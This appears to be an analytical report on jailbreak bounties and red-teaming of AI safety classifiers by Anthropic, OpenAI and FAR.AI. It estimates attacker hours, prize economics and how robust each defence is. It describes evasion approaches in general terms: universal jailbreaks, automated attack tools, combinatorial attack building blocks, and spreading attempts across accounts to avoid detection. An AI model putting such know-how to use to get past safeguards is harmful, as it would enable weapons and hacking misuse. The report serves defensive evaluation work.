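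The total of 3,700 hours is also uncertain, partly because it leaves out most visitors. Anthropic counted only the 339 people who passed at least one question, to focus on those with jailbreaking experience. Altogether, 13,960 people spent over 10,000 hours on the demo. Those who never passed a question averaged less than half an hour each, so most were probably just curious. But some must have tried seriously and failed at the first level, and the pooled hours should include their time. With all 10,000 hours counted, the interval for one discovery becomes about 1,800 to 395,000 hours.

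The 3,700-hour total may also be slightly too low. Jan Leike, a researcher at Anthropic, gave the same totals of 3,700 hours and 300,000 messages in a post on 9 February (The Decoder, 2025), when the first person had just cleared all eight levels and nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic repeated these totals after the demo closed. If Leike's figures were correct at the time and people kept up their pace, the final total should have been closer to 4,300 hours. The difference matters little when the upper end of the interval is 220 times the lower end.

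The $55,000 in prizes comes to about $15 for each of the 3,700 hours. The bounty paid about $20 an hour on the same basis, almost all of it for partial successes and the rest for answering the survey. Few experienced security researchers would work for $15 an hour, so curiosity, reputation or the hope of winning must have motivated many participants. An attacker who had to hire people of similar skill would pay much more. The winners received about $275 for each hour they reported, but the other 335 people received nothing.

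### How the demo differed from a real attack

Anthropic says the demo was easier than a real attack because it had an automatic grader and the defence did not change. The grader judged every answer immediately and for free, so participants could quickly drop a strategy that produced fluent but useless text. They sent about 80 messages an hour, while someone who had to check each answer in a laboratory might manage a few a month.

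The frozen defence let participants build on a partial success from the day before, knowing that it would still work. It also meant they didn't need to hide their attempts. At the demo's average pace, someone who worked for 50 hours would have sent about 4,000 messages, and the classifiers would have blocked many of them. In normal operation that could have led Anthropic to investigate, so a real attacker would have to spread the attempts over many accounts or work much more slowly.

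Participants also knew all eight target questions in advance, so they could adjust a strategy until it worked on those eight. The public results don't show whether the winning strategy would have worked on a question its finders hadn't seen. Someone planning a real weapon doesn't know at the start everything they will need to ask, so they would want a strategy that also works on new questions.

In other respects the demo was harder than a real attack, chiefly because it lasted only a week. If people spread their effort evenly, they spent about 2,600 hours in the first five days without clearing all the levels, then about 1,100 hours in the last two days clearing them four times, or about once every 260 hours. Participants were still becoming more effective when Anthropic closed the demo, and a determined group would have kept going. The average of 925 hours per success may therefore be too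 high for attackers who have already spent a week learning the system. However, the bounty gave people two months and produced no universal jailbreak, although its classifiers were much stricter.

The prizes may also have discouraged some people. Anthropic announced them on 5 February, the third day, so anyone working only for money had less than a week. It promised $10,000 to the first person to clear all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Anyone who expected to finish second had little financial reason to continue, because Anthropic did not decide to pay the other two winners until after the demo had ended. A real attacker could still use a universal jailbreak even if someone else had found one first.

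## Four Anthropic classifier systems under repeated bounties, 2025 to 2026

After the public demo, Anthropic went back to invited testers and ran new bounties as it rebuilt its classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems from these bounties. In each test, participants had to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic graded the answers much as it had in the first bounty.

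The first system, which protected Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had one classifier for the prompt and a smaller one for the answer. Neither received the whole exchange.

The second system replaced both classifiers with one that read the prompt and then the answer as the model wrote it. It guarded Claude Opus 4 and cost about 50% more to run, because the classifier reading every answer was larger.

The third system, also on Opus 4, screened every exchange with a classifier that used little compute. It sent about 10% of exchanges to a stronger classifier, built from a newer model, which decided whether to block them.

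The fourth system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. It screened exchanges with a probe, a simple formula that scores the activations the model already computes while writing. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a stronger classifier, and the system combined the two scores.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | All eight questions answered | Finder's hours |
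|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 4 | 27 (mean of the four) |
| 2. Whole-exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 1 | 100 (that one) |
| 3. Cheap screen, then classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | none | 33 (mean of the five) |
| 4. Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | none | 30 (the only one) |

Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody found a universal jailbreak in the fourth system, meaning an attack that works on all eight target questions. The one high-risk attack on that system must have worked on six or seven, since high-risk means more than five. That would make it universal under the definition in a footnote to the same paper, which requires only a majority of the target questions. It would also meet FAR.AI's 75% threshold.

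The paper gives pooled hours only for the fourth system. Cunningham and colleagues estimate 1,736 hours from usage logs, or about 114 queries an hour. They counted in five-minute intervals, so the total may be too low. One high-risk discovery in that time gives a 95% interval of about 310 to 69,000 hours for the mean time per discovery. For an attack that gets all eight questions answered, the rule of three gives a lower bound of about 580 hours. The first bounty gave a higher bound, 1,570 hours, because participants spent longer on it, so the two bounds don't show which system was harder to break.

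If participants worked at the same pace in the other campaigns, they spent about 6,100 hours on the first system, 2,000 on the second and 5,000 on the third. Each attack that got all eight questions answered on the first system would then have taken about 1,500 hours across all participants. The people who found those attacks reported spending an average of 27 hours, less than a fiftieth of that.

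### Whether the discovery rate really fell

The fourth system looks 3.7 times as hard to break as the first, measured by queries per high-risk vulnerability. But bounty hunters found only one such vulnerability in the fourth system, so the difference could easily be luck.

If the two systems were equally hard, every query would have the same chance of producing a discovery. Participants made 14 discoveries across both systems and sent 22.2% of their queries to the fourth system, so on average about three of the discoveries would be there. The chance of finding one or none there would be 0.778^14 + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778^13, or about 15%. This is the one-sided p-value, which researchers usually want to be 5% or lower before they treat a difference as real.

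By the same method, the 95% interval for the fourth system's difficulty relative to the first runs from a little over half as hard to break to nearly 160 times as hard. The campaign was too small to show which system is harder to break. If participants had sent another 95,000 queries without a second discovery, the p-value would have fallen to 5%.

The other comparisons with the first system are also inconclusive, except when the three later systems are taken together:

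| Compared with the first system | High-risk vulnerabilities | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 2 against 13 | 0.25 |
| Third | 5 against 13 | 0.11 |
| Fourth | 1 against 13 | 0.15 |
| Second, third and fourth together | 8 against 13 | 0.045 |

Grouping the three later systems makes sense because each has a classifier that reads the prompt and the answer together, which the first system lacks. The pooled result is therefore moderate evidence that this change made high-risk attacks harder to find, by a factor of about 2.3. It gives no sign of progress after that, since if the three later systems were equally hard to break, there would still be about a 50% chance of finding one vulnerability or none in the fourth system.

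All these p-values assume that the discoveries are independent, which is probably wrong. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic writes that many of the jailbreaks it knows of exploit overlapping weaknesses. If the 13 discoveries in the first system were variants of only five attacks, the comparison with the fourth would be five against one, and the p-value would rise from 0.15 to 0.60.

The finders' hours don't settle the matter either. Cunningham and colleagues point out that 30 hours is the longest minimum discovery time of the four systems, so the fastest discovery in each of the others took less. But the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be much quicker than a single one. If every discovery took 30 hours on average, with a constant chance of success per hour, the fastest of 13 would take a little over two hours on average. In the second system, one person needed 100 hours, and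 the other must have needed less than 30, because that system's minimum was below 30. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that discovery times depend heavily on how much red-teaming a system receives.

Some separate evidence supports the fourth design. Cunningham and colleagues tested several classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. A probe combined with a small classifier let fewer attacks through than either did alone, partly because the two made different mistakes. The researchers used the same exchanges to choose how to weight the two scores, which slightly overstates how well the combination works, although equal weights did nearly as well. The attacks were static, so the test doesn't measure how long a person would need to find a new one.

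### What changed between the campaigns

In May 2025, Anthropic opened its first bounty since the demo, offering up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025). It invited people from the 2024 programme as well as new applicants. The bounty closed on 18 May, and four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new one on Claude Opus 4. Across the four campaigns that Cunningham and colleagues compare, the top prize ranged from $25,000 to $35,000.

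Anthropic changed several other conditions along the way, mostly between the second system and the third:

| Condition | First two systems | Last two systems | Probable effect on the later discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded model | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then Opus 4 | Opus 4, then Sonnet 4.5 | small |
| Target questions | the original eight | four of the eight replaced | unclear |
| Practice material | not part of the programme | the old questions, with their rubrics | higher |
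| Access to the model | API credits | free | lower |
| Largest prizes | lower | up to $35,000, with bonuses for detail | higher |
| Prizes for less universal attacks | higher | lower | lower |

Free access can lower the discovery rate, which is measured per query, even if the system is no harder to break. Someone with limited credits has a reason to think before sending each query, but the same person may send many more per discovery when queries are free.

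The new prizes could also have lowered the count. Anthropic cut the rewards for attacks that worked on fewer questions, so someone who had six answers had less reason to submit them and more reason to keep working on the last two. On the other hand, the practice questions and rubrics showed participants what a good answer looked like, which Anthropic found improved their submissions. That improvement would tend to make the later systems look weaker than they were.

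Cunningham and colleagues don't think the change of model affected the comparison much, because the earlier research found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. But newer models may have better refusal training than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The participants changed too. Some had been attacking Anthropic's classifiers since 2024 and knew much more by the end of 2025. If increasingly skilled attackers found jailbreaks at a constant rate, that would mean the defence had improved. It isn't possible to say whether these changes together make the later systems look better or worse than they are.

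### Successful attacks from outside the bounty

Bounty participants sent 569,000 queries to the third system without getting all eight questions answered. By the rule of three, this suggests that getting all eight answered takes at least 190,000 queries on average. But expert red-teamers outside the bounty used automated tools to find universal jailbreaks in the same system.

Cunningham and colleagues mention these jailbreaks only in a footnote, without identifying the experts or giving the number of jailbreaks or the hours they took. In the acknowledgements, they thank AISI, FAR.AI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, for attacking various versions of the system. Anthropic says in an account of its work with the two governments that AISI and CAISI tested several versions of its classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1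 before release.

The bounty may have missed these jailbreaks because it offers little reward for building good tools. A participant who spends 300 hours writing an automated attack may win one prize, or nothing if the attack fails. A government red team can reuse the same program on every model it tests, so it spends much less development time per model. The bounty therefore attracts many short attempts and few long ones, and the short attempts combined don't find everything a long one might.

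A criminal group that expected to use a jailbreak for months might think it worth spending the same few hundred hours on programming, particularly if it could reuse the tools after Anthropic blocked the first attack. The bounty result is more informative about an individual who has some jailbreaking experience but hasn't built any tools.

For the fourth system, the paper reports only bounty results, with none from outside experts. Anthropic announced in January 2026 that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak in it. The evidence for the fourth system's robustness is much weaker than what the third seemed to have before outside experts attacked it, because participants had sent the third nearly three times as many queries.

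### The defender's costs

The reduction in Anthropic's compute is much clearer than any increase in the effort required of attackers. The table lists the compute each system needed, relative to 100 for the first system, and the number of queries participants made per high-risk vulnerability.

| System | Compute | Share of real traffic refused | Queries per high-risk vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
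| 1. Separate classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 53,000 |
| 2. Whole-exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 113,000 |
| 3. Cheap screen, then classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% | 114,000 |
| 4. Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 |

Most of the compute saved between the third and fourth systems comes from the screen. If the stronger classifier uses one unit of compute per exchange, the third system's screen used about a third of a unit and ran on every exchange, while the stronger classifier ran on a tenth of them. That system therefore used about 0.43 units per exchange, and the screen accounted for 77% of that. In the fourth system, the screen uses almost no compute and the stronger classifier runs on 5.5% of exchanges, so the total is about 0.055 units per exchange. This is about an eighth of the third system's total, which matches the saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

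The probe takes little extra computation because the guarded model has already done most of the work it needs. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 needs about 377,000 operations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

One way to compare the systems is to divide the attacker's queries per vulnerability by the defender's compute. By that measure, the fourth system gives about 100 times as much protection per unit of compute as the first. It took 3.7 times as many queries per vulnerability and used about 1/29 of the compute. Only the difference in queries could be due to chance. At the bottom of the 95% interval, the fourth system would take a little over half as many queries per vulnerability as the first, but it would still give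 about 16 times as much protection per unit of compute.

This ratio helps a company decide which classifier to run, but a cheaper classifier raises the attacker's costs only if the company spends the savings on better protection or protects models it would otherwise have left without classifiers. In February 2026 Anthropic still listed several models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, under its lower standard of protection because it considered them too limited to add much to the risk.

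Refusals did not fall as steadily as compute. The fourth system refused 0.05% of traffic, slightly more than the second and third. Anthropic measured this rate over December 2025 by running the system on real traffic without letting it block anything. It measured the other three after deployment, so small differences between the figures mean little. All four systems refused far less than the prototype in the first bounty, which refused 44%.

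An average refusal rate over all traffic can hide a higher rate for scientists. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe, used alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did. In the finished system, a flagged request goes to the stronger classifier before the system decides whether to block it, but the paper doesn't give a refusal rate for scientific work.

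### The standing bounty in 2026

By February 2026, Anthropic was offering up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Participants signed a non-disclosure agreement, received free access to a guarded model and tried to get answers to eight questions about biology. Anthropic could train its classifiers on their attempts, and it paid smaller amounts for less universal attacks to keep people interested. On average, more than 100 people had been active each month since May 2025. Before making a significant change to its classifiers, the company generally ran a separate bounty on the new version.

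A continuing bounty also gives evidence of how long jailbreaks survive. In May 2025 Anthropic had predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic says it had not learned of any public universal jailbreak since launching the classifiers. But testers had found some jailbreaks privately, and Anthropic took longer to fix them than it had hoped and was still working on the most recent. Until each one was fixed, anyone who found the same weakness independently could have used it.

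Anthropic also acknowledges that the programme would become less useful if a universal jailbreak were worth more to a buyer than the bounty pays. It hires companies to monitor black markets for signs of this. It had found no universal jailbreaks for sale, though it admits its contractors may have failed to get into the places where people sell them.

*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that for 11 months, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not cover the exchanges of contractors who gave feedback on its models. Anyone misusing that access would have had to get past the model's refusal training but not the classifiers. A bounty could not have revealed this gap, however many hours participants spent attacking the classifiers, because it only tests traffic that the classifiers screen.

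### A bounty for hacking requests

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with new classifiers for hacking requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a bounty run with Gray Swan. Participants had to get a guarded model to carry out tasks such as exploiting a security flaw or writing ransomware. Anthropic chose tasks that its models could usually complete without the classifiers, so a failed attempt would normally mean the safeguards had worked.

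The public part of the bounty used Claude Opus 4.8 with almost the same safeguards as Fable 5. By 5 June, participants had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took about 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak, so the lower bound on the time to find one is about 330 pooled hours. They found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task, and both tasks were simpler ones that also have legitimate uses. Two discoveries in 1,000 hours give a 95% interval of about 140 to 4,100 hours for the mean time to find a single-task jailbreak.

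A private bounty on Fable 5 received 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded. If each submission was one attempt and took as long as an attempt in the public bounty, all 2,000 took only about 20 hours. Anthropic found that the difficulty of the task made it hard to keep participants engaged, and continued the programme by paying them by the hour.

Participants faced limits that many attackers would not. They could not use the API, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a classifier blocked them. In a separate internal test, Anthropic let an AI agent go back in this way and take up to 400 turns on each task. The agent completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks against Fable 5, compared with 57% against Opus 4.8 and 73% against Opus 4.7, both with their standard safeguards. The new classifiers made a large difference to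 this attacker, though the test doesn't measure how long an expert would need.

Outside experts again got further than the bounty participants:

| Tester | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | a few hours | a jailbreak for single questions about hacking |
| AISI | about two more days | some steps of longer hacking tasks, but not complete ones reliably |
| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | five days to adapt an earlier attack | one difficult task and several simpler ones |
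| Trajectory Labs, with an automated method | about five days | some answers to single questions, no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs, a testing company | about 20 hours | no success on a ransomware task |

Anthropic had expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, and these results are roughly consistent with that. AISI warned that its figures were interim and that it had spent some of the time adapting its methods to longer tasks, so the figures can't be compared directly with the six hours it spent on GPT-5.5. AISI was also still improving its attack when Anthropic released the model, so a full universal jailbreak could have taken slightly more than two days or far longer.

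Public claims of jailbreaks followed soon after the release. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic disputed one alleged jailbreak of Fable 5. On 15 June, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that another jailbreak, which Anthropic called potentially "narrow, non-universal", had led to a response from the US government. Willison (2026) was discussing Anthropic's Mythos models, which share Fable 5's underlying model. Whether a jailbreak is universal matters less for hacking than for biology, because a single working exploit can do serious damage, while a biological weapons project may need dozens of answers.

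After making Fable 5 available again, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne for reports of hacking jailbreaks and proposed a scale for grading them on four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily an attacker could obtain it. On the last criterion, a technique that takes months of specialist work to find scores zero and one that is already public gets the highest score, so publishing a jailbreak could raise its score from the minimum to the maximum.

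## OpenAI's biology bounties, and what a prize reveals about cost

OpenAI has offered prizes for universal jailbreaks in biology since July 2025. It has published the prizes and entry conditions but, unlike Anthropic, has apparently not published results or the hours participants spent. The prizes are therefore the main public evidence, though weak, of what these searches cost.

### Four programmes in a year

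In its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), OpenAI asked for one prompt that would get ChatGPT Agent to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry. The *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept the ten questions and the prizes. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) had five questions, all on biology, and covered the model only in Codex Desktop, an app for OpenAI's coding assistant. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned this into a private programme with no end date and doubled the main prize.

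| Announced | Target | Questions | Prize for a universal jailbreak | Prize for using several prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | ten | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | ten | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | five | $25,000 | none |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until 27 July | not announced | $50,000 | none announced |

In the first three programmes, only the first person to succeed could win the full prize. The July 2026 announcement doesn't say whether that is still the rule. In all four, OpenAI could also pay smaller amounts for partial successes, at its discretion.

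OpenAI invited some red-teamers it already trusted and chose the rest from applications. Applicants for the GPT-5 programme had to give their affiliation and track record and write a 150-word plan. Participants in every programme had to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which in the first three covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

The attack had to work from a new conversation, so it couldn't rely on anything the model had accepted earlier. From GPT-5 onwards, it also had to avoid triggering OpenAI's moderation. That made the requirements stricter than they were for ChatGPT Agent, although the number of questions was the same. An attack that triggered moderation could still be useful to a criminal with spare accounts, who might tolerate an occasional flag.

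The public terms of the first three programmes ask for a single "prompt", which could be narrower than the reusable strategy Anthropic asks for, since it could exclude an attack that has to be reworded for each question. But in the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI describes the task as solving the challenges with "a single jailbreak strategy", so OpenAI may interpret the rule loosely.

Cutting the questions from ten to five probably made the 2026 challenge easier. If an attack had an independent 80% chance of passing each question, it would have an 11% chance of passing all ten and a 33% chance of passing all five. The real difference would be smaller, because an attack that works on one question is more likely to work on the next, and OpenAI may also have chosen harder questions.

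### No published winners

OpenAI does not appear to have announced whether anyone has won any of these prizes, though it does publish some other test results. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reports that four private red-teaming organisations spent more than a month looking for jailbreaks, starting on 3 June 2026, and that it dealt with everything they found before launch. The card's safeguards section gives no bounty result, and neither does the same section of the GPT-6 Astra card, which OpenAI published almost a year after testing began on GPT-5.

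This silence is hard to interpret because the non-disclosure agreement barred participants from announcing a win or describing a failed attempt. It would be the same whether someone won the prize in the first week or hardly anyone tried for it.

According to the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI ran the programme to learn whether a reproducible universal jailbreak existed after release and, if so, to fix it quickly. Measuring the cost of finding one was not a stated aim, but a result would still have been useful to outsiders. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-5.5's knowledge of biology before release but did not systematically test its safeguards against jailbreaks, and remained unsure whether a highly motivated user could get around them.

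### How much work a prize can pay for

Someone who enters only for the money should spend no more than the prize multiplied by their chance of winning it. With a $25,000 prize and a 10% chance of being first, their expected winnings are $2,500, which justifies up to 25 hours of work if their time is worth $100 an hour.

The same calculation works for all the participants together. Ten people with a 10% chance each can justify 25 hours apiece, and fifty people with a 2% chance each can justify five, so the total is 250 hours in both cases. If there is only an even chance that anyone will win, the total falls to 125 hours. At this rate, a $25,000 prize pays for at most 250 pooled hours, and the $50,000 prize for at most 500.

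This is very little compared with the searches Anthropic measured. Participants in its public demo spent about 3,700 hours and found one clearly universal jailbreak. At $100 an hour, their time would have cost $370,000, or about 15 times OpenAI's original prize. If GPT-5 was as hard to jailbreak, a person of average skill who wanted $100 an hour had no financial reason to try.

People do work for less. Anthropic's payments averaged $15 to $20 per pooled hour, and at that rate $25,000 would pay for roughly 1,250 to 1,670 hours. OpenAI has not said how many people took part, so it is unclear whether its bounty attracted that much effort or far less.

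The prize could still pay the best attackers well. In 2025, AISI's experts took just over seven hours to develop a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one leading model. Someone who could do the same to GPT-5 and was sure of being first would earn about $3,500 an hour. Meeting OpenAI's conditions might take longer, but even a 10% chance of winning would easily justify seven hours of work. An unclaimed prize would then suggest either that people with this level of skill had not entered or that GPT-5 was considerably harder to jailbreak than the model AISI attacked.

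A claimed prize shows that the winner thought the attempt worthwhile. If he was working for money, he expected his costs to be lower than the prize times his chance of winning. But he may have misjudged his chances or entered out of curiosity. Counting only his hours would also leave out the time spent by everyone who failed.

The strength of the evidence from an unclaimed prize depends on how hard people tried to win it. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards are equally likely to be weak or strong, and that participants would need an average of 200 hours between them to beat weak safeguards and 5,000 to beat strong ones. The table gives the chance that the prize goes unclaimed in each case, assuming a constant chance of success per hour.

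| Total hours spent | Unclaimed if weak | Unclaimed if strong | Probability of strong safeguards if unclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 100 | 61% | 98% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 82% | 99% |

An unclaimed prize is barely informative after 100 hours of work. After 1,000 hours, it is strong evidence that the safeguards are not weak, but it doesn't show whether finding a jailbreak would take 5,000 hours or 50,000. A prize that pays for only 250 hours at ordinary professional rates may never attract 1,000 hours of serious work.

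The smaller prize in the 2025 programmes, $10,000, could also have drawn effort away from universal jailbreaks. In Anthropic's demo, four participants got every question answered, but only one had a clearly universal strategy. If successes came in the same proportion in OpenAI's programmes, and each could earn its full prize, participants would earn $40,000 from the easier task for every $25,000 from universal jailbreaks. OpenAI dropped the $10,000 prize in 2026, which gave participants more reason to concentrate on a single prompt but also removed a consolation prize that may have persuaded some of them to enter.

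### Why OpenAI may have doubled the prize

OpenAI gave no reason for raising the prize to $50,000. If it believed that jailbreaks had become twice as hard to find, it would have to pay about twice as much to keep the same people interested. A model that is harder to jailbreak cannot explain the whole increase, because OpenAI also raised the prize for GPT-5.5, less than three months after offering $25,000 for the same model and 18 days before testing on it ended. OpenAI could, however, have strengthened the safeguards around GPT-5.5 in the meantime.

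The evidence on GPT-5.6 is mixed. Without its classifiers, the model showed no improvement over GPT-5.5 on biology. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 5.8% of OpenAI's fixed set of high-risk prompts, compared with 11.5% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 handled a separate set of biology requests slightly less safely.

OpenAI changed the classifiers for GPT-5.6 Sol, adding detectors that read the model's internal activations and can pause an answer while a second system checks it. These may have made the whole system much harder to jailbreak. The bounty would be a good test of this, but only if OpenAI published the hours spent and the results.

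OpenAI may also have had too few participants, or too few good ones. A higher prize would help with that even if the target had not changed, and so would a permanent programme. Someone who spends 100 hours building tools for a three-month bounty has little time to make that work worthwhile, but in a permanent programme they could reuse the tools on the next model. Anthropic was already running a standing bounty, so OpenAI may have been competing for the same people.

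OpenAI may also have raised the prize because a jailbreak could now do more harm. GPT-5.6 was the most capable model the company had released, and a jailbreak does more harm when the model is more useful to an attacker. In that case, OpenAI would pay more for a jailbreak even if it took no longer to find. The doubled prize does not show which of these reasons mattered most, so it is poor evidence that the cost of an attack doubled.

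OpenAI is also willing to spend more on looking for jailbreaks than it offers as a prize. Even at an illustrative $1 per chip-hour, its automated search of GPT-5.6 would have cost at least $700,000, or 14 times the new prize.

### People the terms put off

Paying only the first finder discourages anyone who expects to start late. OpenAI admitted people to the GPT-5.5 programme in groups, so those who joined later could be competing with people who had been working for weeks. Suppose a newcomer would have a 10% chance of winning if the prize were still available, but thinks there is a 50% chance that someone has already won it. The newcomer's overall chance is then 5%, and the work they can justify falls from 25 hours to 12.5.

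The effect is worse for people who need time to prepare. A specialist who must spend 40 hours adapting his tools before he can succeed risks wasting all 40 if someone else finishes first, while someone who tries a few quick ideas risks very little.

The non-disclosure agreement also takes away the chance to publish. Security researchers often build their careers on published findings, which can be worth more to them than a small chance of $25,000. Under OpenAI's terms, a researcher who fails gets no money and can't publish the findings. The agreement does improve safety by keeping working jailbreaks from becoming public.

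Vetting also keeps out some capable people. OpenAI asks for a name and an affiliation, which may exclude those who jailbreak models under a pseudonym. The remaining participants may be as skilled as criminals, but they are a different group, so their failure would be weak evidence that people who could not or would not apply would also fail.

### What other buyers pay

Few developers were offering prizes for jailbreaks when OpenAI began. According to the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison, *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities*, Google's programme accepted some attacks on its models, such as extracting training data, but excluded jailbreaks. Meta limited its bounties to privacy and security problems, and DeepSeek had none. These policies may have changed since.

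0DIN, which buys reports of flaws in AI models, lists $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak that gets a model to produce restricted content. At $100 an hour, that pays for five to ten hours of work. OpenAI's current prize is 50 to 100 times as high, but that ratio doesn't measure how much longer a universal jailbreak takes to find, because the two buyers want different things and an ordinary jailbreak may work on only one kind of request.

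OpenAI's separate bounty for conventional security flaws now offers up to $172,000 with bonuses for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*), more than three times the biology prize. Again, the amount probably depends more on the damage a flaw could do than on the hours needed to find it.

Prices on the criminal market would be more informative, because they would show how much an attacker will pay to avoid finding a jailbreak himself. Anthropic's contractors looked for universal jailbreaks for sale but had found none by February 2026. Legal bounties affect what a criminal would have to offer, because a finder who can collect $50,000 from OpenAI has no financial reason to sell for less. Selling to criminals also carries legal risks.

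This protection is weaker if the company pays only once. After someone has claimed a first-finder prize, anyone who finds a different jailbreak is not guaranteed a payment, so even a modest criminal offer would beat the bounty. A seller can also sell the same jailbreak repeatedly. Ten buyers at $6,000 each would bring in more than OpenAI's prize, if the jailbreak kept working long enough for the seller to find them. Each sale makes OpenAI more likely to notice and block the attack, which limits the seller's earnings. He may also struggle to find ten buyers for a biology jailbreak, since few people want to build a biological weapon. But the harm a buyer could do depends little on how much he can pay.

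## FAR.AI's estimate in dollars for the models of mid-2026

The research group FAR.AI measured the price of a universal jailbreak more directly than a bounty can, by paying for the models' answers itself and counting how many attacks worked. It ran the same attacks on four flagship models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. It tested Gemini in the week of 29 June 2026 and the other three in the week of 13 July.

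### 1,500 attacks on 360 requests

Timm and colleagues assembled the attacks from 67 building blocks, most adapted from public sources. The blocks allow more than 100 million valid combinations. A program drew 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500. All were static attacks, which an attacker writes in advance and doesn't adjust to the target's replies. FAR.AI left out iterative attacks, in which the attacker does adjust and which can be much more powerful, because it wanted a minimum standard that every model should meet.

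The 360 harmful requests cover chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking, with 72 requests in each domain. Half are technical questions whose answers have little innocent use, and two outside experts rated each of these. The other half state a harmful purpose openly.

An answer counted as a success if three automatic graders found that it complied with the request, stayed on topic and contained at least half of the harmful points on a rubric. Sharma and colleagues had taken their rubrics from an unguarded version of the target model. Timm and colleagues took theirs from a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. A pass therefore shows that the target model provided much of what a downloadable model already provides, but not that it added anything.

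Sending every request with every attack would have taken 540,000 queries per model, so the researchers filtered the attacks in three stages, separately for each domain:

| Stage | Requests per domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 |
| 3 | all 72 | 54 (75%) |

An attack that passed the third stage counted as a universal jailbreak in that domain. The filter probably discarded few good attacks, because one that works on 75% of requests has a 97% chance of succeeding at least four times out of eight. An attack that works on 25% of requests has an 11% chance.

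### Random attacks and expert-chosen attacks

Two of the models yielded hundreds of universal jailbreaks, and the other two yielded none. The table counts each attack once, even if it was universal in several domains.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
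| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The average cost per jailbreak is FAR.AI's spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found, which implies that the random search cost about $3,700 in total on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. The 95% intervals for the average, which account for chance in the number found, are about $46 to $74 for Grok and $180 to $440 for Gemini. Grok was therefore cheaper to jailbreak by this method, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

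According to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain. That is wrong, because none of the universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 worked in biology. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, was more accurate in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, where he recalled that the broadest attack worked in four domains.

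On Grok, 77% of the red-teamer's attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, a 12-fold difference. On Gemini the difference was 26-fold. Timm and colleagues call it roughly tenfold, but they compare the total number of universal attacks found, and the red-teamer wrote only half as many attacks as there were random ones.

The expert's attacks mostly exposed the same weaknesses as the random attacks, but more efficiently. Across the ten combinations of domain and model for Grok and Gemini, the success rates of random and expert-chosen attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93. Gleave attributes much of the expert's advantage to common sense, such as not combining building blocks that do the same job, and some to experience of what has worked on other models. The expert's attacks were also more likely to work in several domains.

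The API cost is almost irrelevant for someone with this skill. He would need one or two attacks on average to find a universal jailbreak for some domain on Grok, and most of his API bill would come from checking that it worked reliably. His own time would be the main expense, but Timm and colleagues don't report how long the red-teamer spent composing the 500 attacks.

### The cost formula

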